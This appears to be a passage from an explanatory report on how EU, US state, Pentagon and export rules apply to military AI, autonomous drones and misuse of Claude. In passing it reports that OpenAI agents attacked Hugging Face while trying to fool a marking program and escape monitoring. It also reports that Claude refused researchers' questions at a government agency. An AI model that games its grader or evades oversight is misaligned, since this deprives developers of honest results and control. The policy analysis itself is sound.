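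However, a company about to sell shares has little reason to tell investors that its product helped a rocket programme in Yemen, or that its safeguards let some of the requests through, so these admissions make the basic facts more believable. Part of the hacking case also has outside support, because Microsoft had published a report in July on the method the hackers used to infect hotel guests' devices. No outsider appears to have checked the drone-swarm case in the same way.

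Anthropic does not object to drone swarms in general. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* reports that the company entered a $100 million Pentagon competition in early 2026 with a plan for Claude to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a swarm. People would have chosen the targets and could have shut the system down. Anthropic did not win. Its proposal differed from the Russian project in who decided to attack, but it shows that Anthropic has a commercial interest in military drones as well as a safety interest in restricting them.

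The biology trial has a better claim to independence. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, and Sentinel Bio, which pays for work against biological threats. These two might have hoped for different results. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither controlled the design, and the researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial began.

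Anthropic's records may understate misuse because they cover only its own models, and careful attackers can choose others. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Klein said some users had moved to open-source models when Claude became too troublesome for them. He also said of AI misuse, "It's no longer hypothetical," referring to surveillance, repression and influence operations, not drones or germs. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state. Anthropic banned the account, but the system still works because the government runs it on its own computers with other models.

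## Which existing rules reach military AI

Anthropic was enforcing its own terms of use, not an AI law, when it banned the Russian freelancers who were building a drone swarm. Several AI laws exclude armies entirely. An argument for an AI law that cites the drones in Ukraine therefore depends on whether that law would apply to drones.

### The exemptions for armies in Europe

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for others, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI systems that people sell, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private companies as well as armies. If a company makes a program that recognises tanks and sells it only to armies,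 the Act does not apply to the program, however inaccurate it is.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If the company also sells its program to cities for counting traffic, the Act applies to the program. According to Verfassungsblog, the line between national security, which is exempt, and public security, which is not, is likely to cause problems. For instance, a police force could call a protest a threat to national security to avoid the Act's limits on face recognition.

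Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the EU AI Act's two reasons for excluding military AI. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and the drafters considered public international law a more suitable framework for military AI. The second reason is sensible, because product law is meant to ensure that devices are safe for the people around them, and a weapon that works properly is dangerous to those people. But states failed to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons in November, as Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports, so international law on military AI is still incomplete.

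The Council of Europe, a separate organisation that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, has its own AI treaty, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The treaty is meant to protect human rights and democracy, but under a clause quoted by SecurityWeek, "matters relating to national defense do not fall within the scope of this Convention". The European Commission (2025) traces the clause to the organisation's Statute, which has kept defence out of its work since 1949. Another clause lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption, though governments must still respect human rights law in those activities.

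Neither text would have applied to the Zaporizhzhia drone even without its exemption, because Russia is not in the EU and the Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022.

### Laws on general-purpose models

The EU's rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers have to test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents.

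The software on a drone is far below this threshold. A small version of YOLOv5, which the Russian V2U drone reportedly runs, needs about 16.5 billion calculations to process a picture and about three times as many to train on it. Its developers trained it on about 118,000 pictures, 300 times each, for a total of roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations. The European threshold is more than five million times higher. A threshold low enough to cover the drone's software would also cover civilian programs, such as those that sort fruit.

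The rules fit the misuse of Claude better. The exemption for armies covers AI systems, not general-purpose models, so Anthropic seems to keep its duties even when an army uses Claude. The Commission's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists four main dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Russia-linked hackers' use of Claude against European organisations falls under cyberattacks. The drone swarm does not clearly fall under any of the four, because it is a conventional weapon.

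California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has a similar gap. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the model contributes in certain ways, such as by giving expert help with biological weapons. Helping with ordinary drone software is not one of those ways. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including the armed forces.

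The California law may not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face either. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but the agents were mostly trying to fool a marking program. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on developers and generally gives them 72 hours to report an incident. One Illinois law restricts how employers use AI in hiring and another stops companies from offering AI as a therapist, but neither applies to weapons.

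On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers the companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A good auditor might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't watching its agents closely enough. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It would have done nothing about the Zaporizhzhia drone, even though Nvidia, a signatory, made the drone's computer.

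### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The United States regulates its own autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before it enters service. They check whether commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, whether engineers have tested the weapon realistically, and whether lawyers consider it lawful. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, US Senator Gallego (2026) points out that the directive also requires limits on where the military uses such weapons and a way to stop them. In 2023 the Pentagon added a working group that collects the information the senior officials need.

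The directive does not ban any particular weapon, a Pentagon official told reporters at the time (Breaking Defense, 2023). It also does not require a person to approve each attack. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Given how the directive defines an autonomous weapon, this can be true only in the loose sense that a person launches the weapon. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the dangers.

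Some weapons don't need the senior review. An FPV drone with terminal guidance is exempt because it counts as semi-autonomous. Supervised guns that defend a base against incoming missiles are also exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review, but not the legal check, when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of waivers, in a provision summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

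If an American unit wanted a drone like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia, the drone would need the full review because nobody could supervise it in flight. The reviewers would ask how often the software confuses a military fuel tank with a civilian one, and what would stop a drone without a radio link from searching too long or too far. The lawyers would probably object to a petrol station in a city as a target. The directive could prevent such a strike by American forces, but only if the reviewers did their job and nobody waived the review.

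The Pentagon may not follow its own guidance closely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its 10 posts, which matters because a review process also depends on having enough people who know the rules. However, ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles come from a 2021 memo that is less binding than a directive.

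### The revision that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Gallego wrote a week later that a rushed revision could shorten testing and reduce commanders' control over the use of force. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relayed The Washington Post. It does not appear to have done so by early December either, so the 2023 version presumably remains in force.

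The Pentagon has moved faster on the weapons themselves. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

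Congress may write some of the rules itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review a legal requirement. In the draft, the committee tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive leaves open. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The military would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

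Read strictly, the requirement to supervise a weapon would forbid autonomy under jamming, as would the ICRC's proposal. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it did not intend a general ban. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. The Senate draft was based mainly on a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. After the November elections, Reed is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). These ideas will therefore probably remain on the agenda whatever happens to this bill.

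### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered companies selling AI models to the military to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic was already supplying Claude under a contract that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon asked it to remove those limits, Anthropic refused.

Dario Amodei gave the company's reasons in a public statement in February. He considered partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracies. He thought fully autonomous weapons might be critical too, but did not think current models were reliable enough to run them. He also argued that AI could combine scattered, harmless-looking records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that surveillance law had not caught up.

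The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military carries out. In court, it said it feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. It had some evidence for this fear, because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

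The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 support Amodei's doubts about reliability, but the Pentagon also had a reasonable argument, since a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do. The Pentagon could have addressed that concern by buying a different model. Instead, on 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Such a designation lets the government bar its contractors from using a company's products. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

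The first case concerned a law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage military systems. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California ruled for Anthropic. She called the company's designation as a supply chain risk "illegal and baseless" and "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company for speaking out by trying to cut it off from unrelated business, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

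The second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority did not think the government had to show hostile intent. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

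The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, since they all train their models and most update them. It strengthens the Pentagon's position against the next company that asks for limits.

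By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling. Unless the challenge succeeds, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts, but Judge Lin's order still blocks the broader designation. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that under the June memorandum, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Other companies therefore now face pressure too.

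Neither court decided whether the military may use AI in fully autonomous weapons. Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits, they would have applied only to Claude. The military could still have used another company's model or a small recognition program like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone.

### Why export controls miss the drones

Governments also control exports to limit the spread of weapons technology. In the Missile Technology Control Regime, 35 countries have agreed to restrict exports of missiles and drones according to how much they can carry and how far. The strictest rules cover those that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The V2U, with its small warhead and short range, falls far below this threshold. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was only 14 kilometres from the front, according to Hindustan Times.

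The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. It includes some drones that can fly for an hour or more and, since 2013, some surveillance and hacking software. But it generally exempts software that anyone can download, such as YOLOv5. Neither regime covers the small computers that run such programs. Russia belongs to both, and because Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, it could block an addition aimed at its own drones.

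The Nvidia Jetson Orin in the Zaporizhzhia drone starts at $249, and students and start-ups can buy one. The main threshold in American controls on advanced AI chips is based on computing power, and the cheapest Jetson Orin reaches about a twentieth of it. Sanctions do forbid American and European companies from selling such computers to Russia, and Nvidia says it does not, but Russian buyers can get them from resellers in other countries.

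New controls on resale could therefore make a difference. The EU already requires exporters of certain sensitive goods to include a contract clause forbidding resale to Russia. Governments could also make distributors identify anyone who places a large order and record the serial numbers of the goods. If investigators then found a Jetson in the wreckage of a drone, they could trace it to the shop that sold it and perhaps to the buyer.

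Suppose that Russia needs 1,200 of these computers a month, about one for each V2U it was reportedly launching in 2025, and that distributors check every order above 50. To avoid these checks, Russian buyers would have to place at least 24 smaller orders. If each of 24 orders had a 5 per cent chance of arousing suspicion, at least one would do so in about 71 per cent of months. That would help investigators find the smugglers. But if distributors blocked only the suspicious orders, they would stop just 5 per cent of the computers on average.

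Smuggling would also raise the price, but not by enough to matter to a state. If the price tripled to $747, Russia would pay about $600,000 more a month for its 1,200 computers. Russia could also switch to Chinese boards, which a rule on Nvidia's distributors would not cover. Resale controls would be a bigger obstacle for a criminal gang or a small armed group, which may not have a network of front companies. They would also hurt Ukrainian manufacturers, students and small robotics firms, which rely on the same cheap computers.

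### Which rules reach which danger

The table includes humanitarian law and the terms of use that companies such as Anthropic set for their models. Humanitarian law applies to Russia even if it refuses to sign future treaties.

| Rule | Autonomous strike | Misuse of a model | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law | Yes, in any armed conflict, but proof and punishment are difficult | Only once someone uses the resulting weapon in a war | Only in an armed conflict |
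| Directive 3000.09 | American weapons only | No | American weapons only, through testing and ways to stop them |
| EU AI Act | No | Partly: hacking and biological weapons, but probably not drone software | Yes for models on the European market, less clearly for those a company uses only internally |
| California and New York laws | No | Only if the possible harm is catastrophic | Mainly a duty to report, in most cases only after death or injury |
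| White House accord | No | Voluntary controls | Voluntary controls and audits |
| A company's terms of use | Only if the weapon uses that company's model | Yes, until the user switches to another model | No |
| Export controls and sanctions | Slightly, by making parts harder to buy | No | No |
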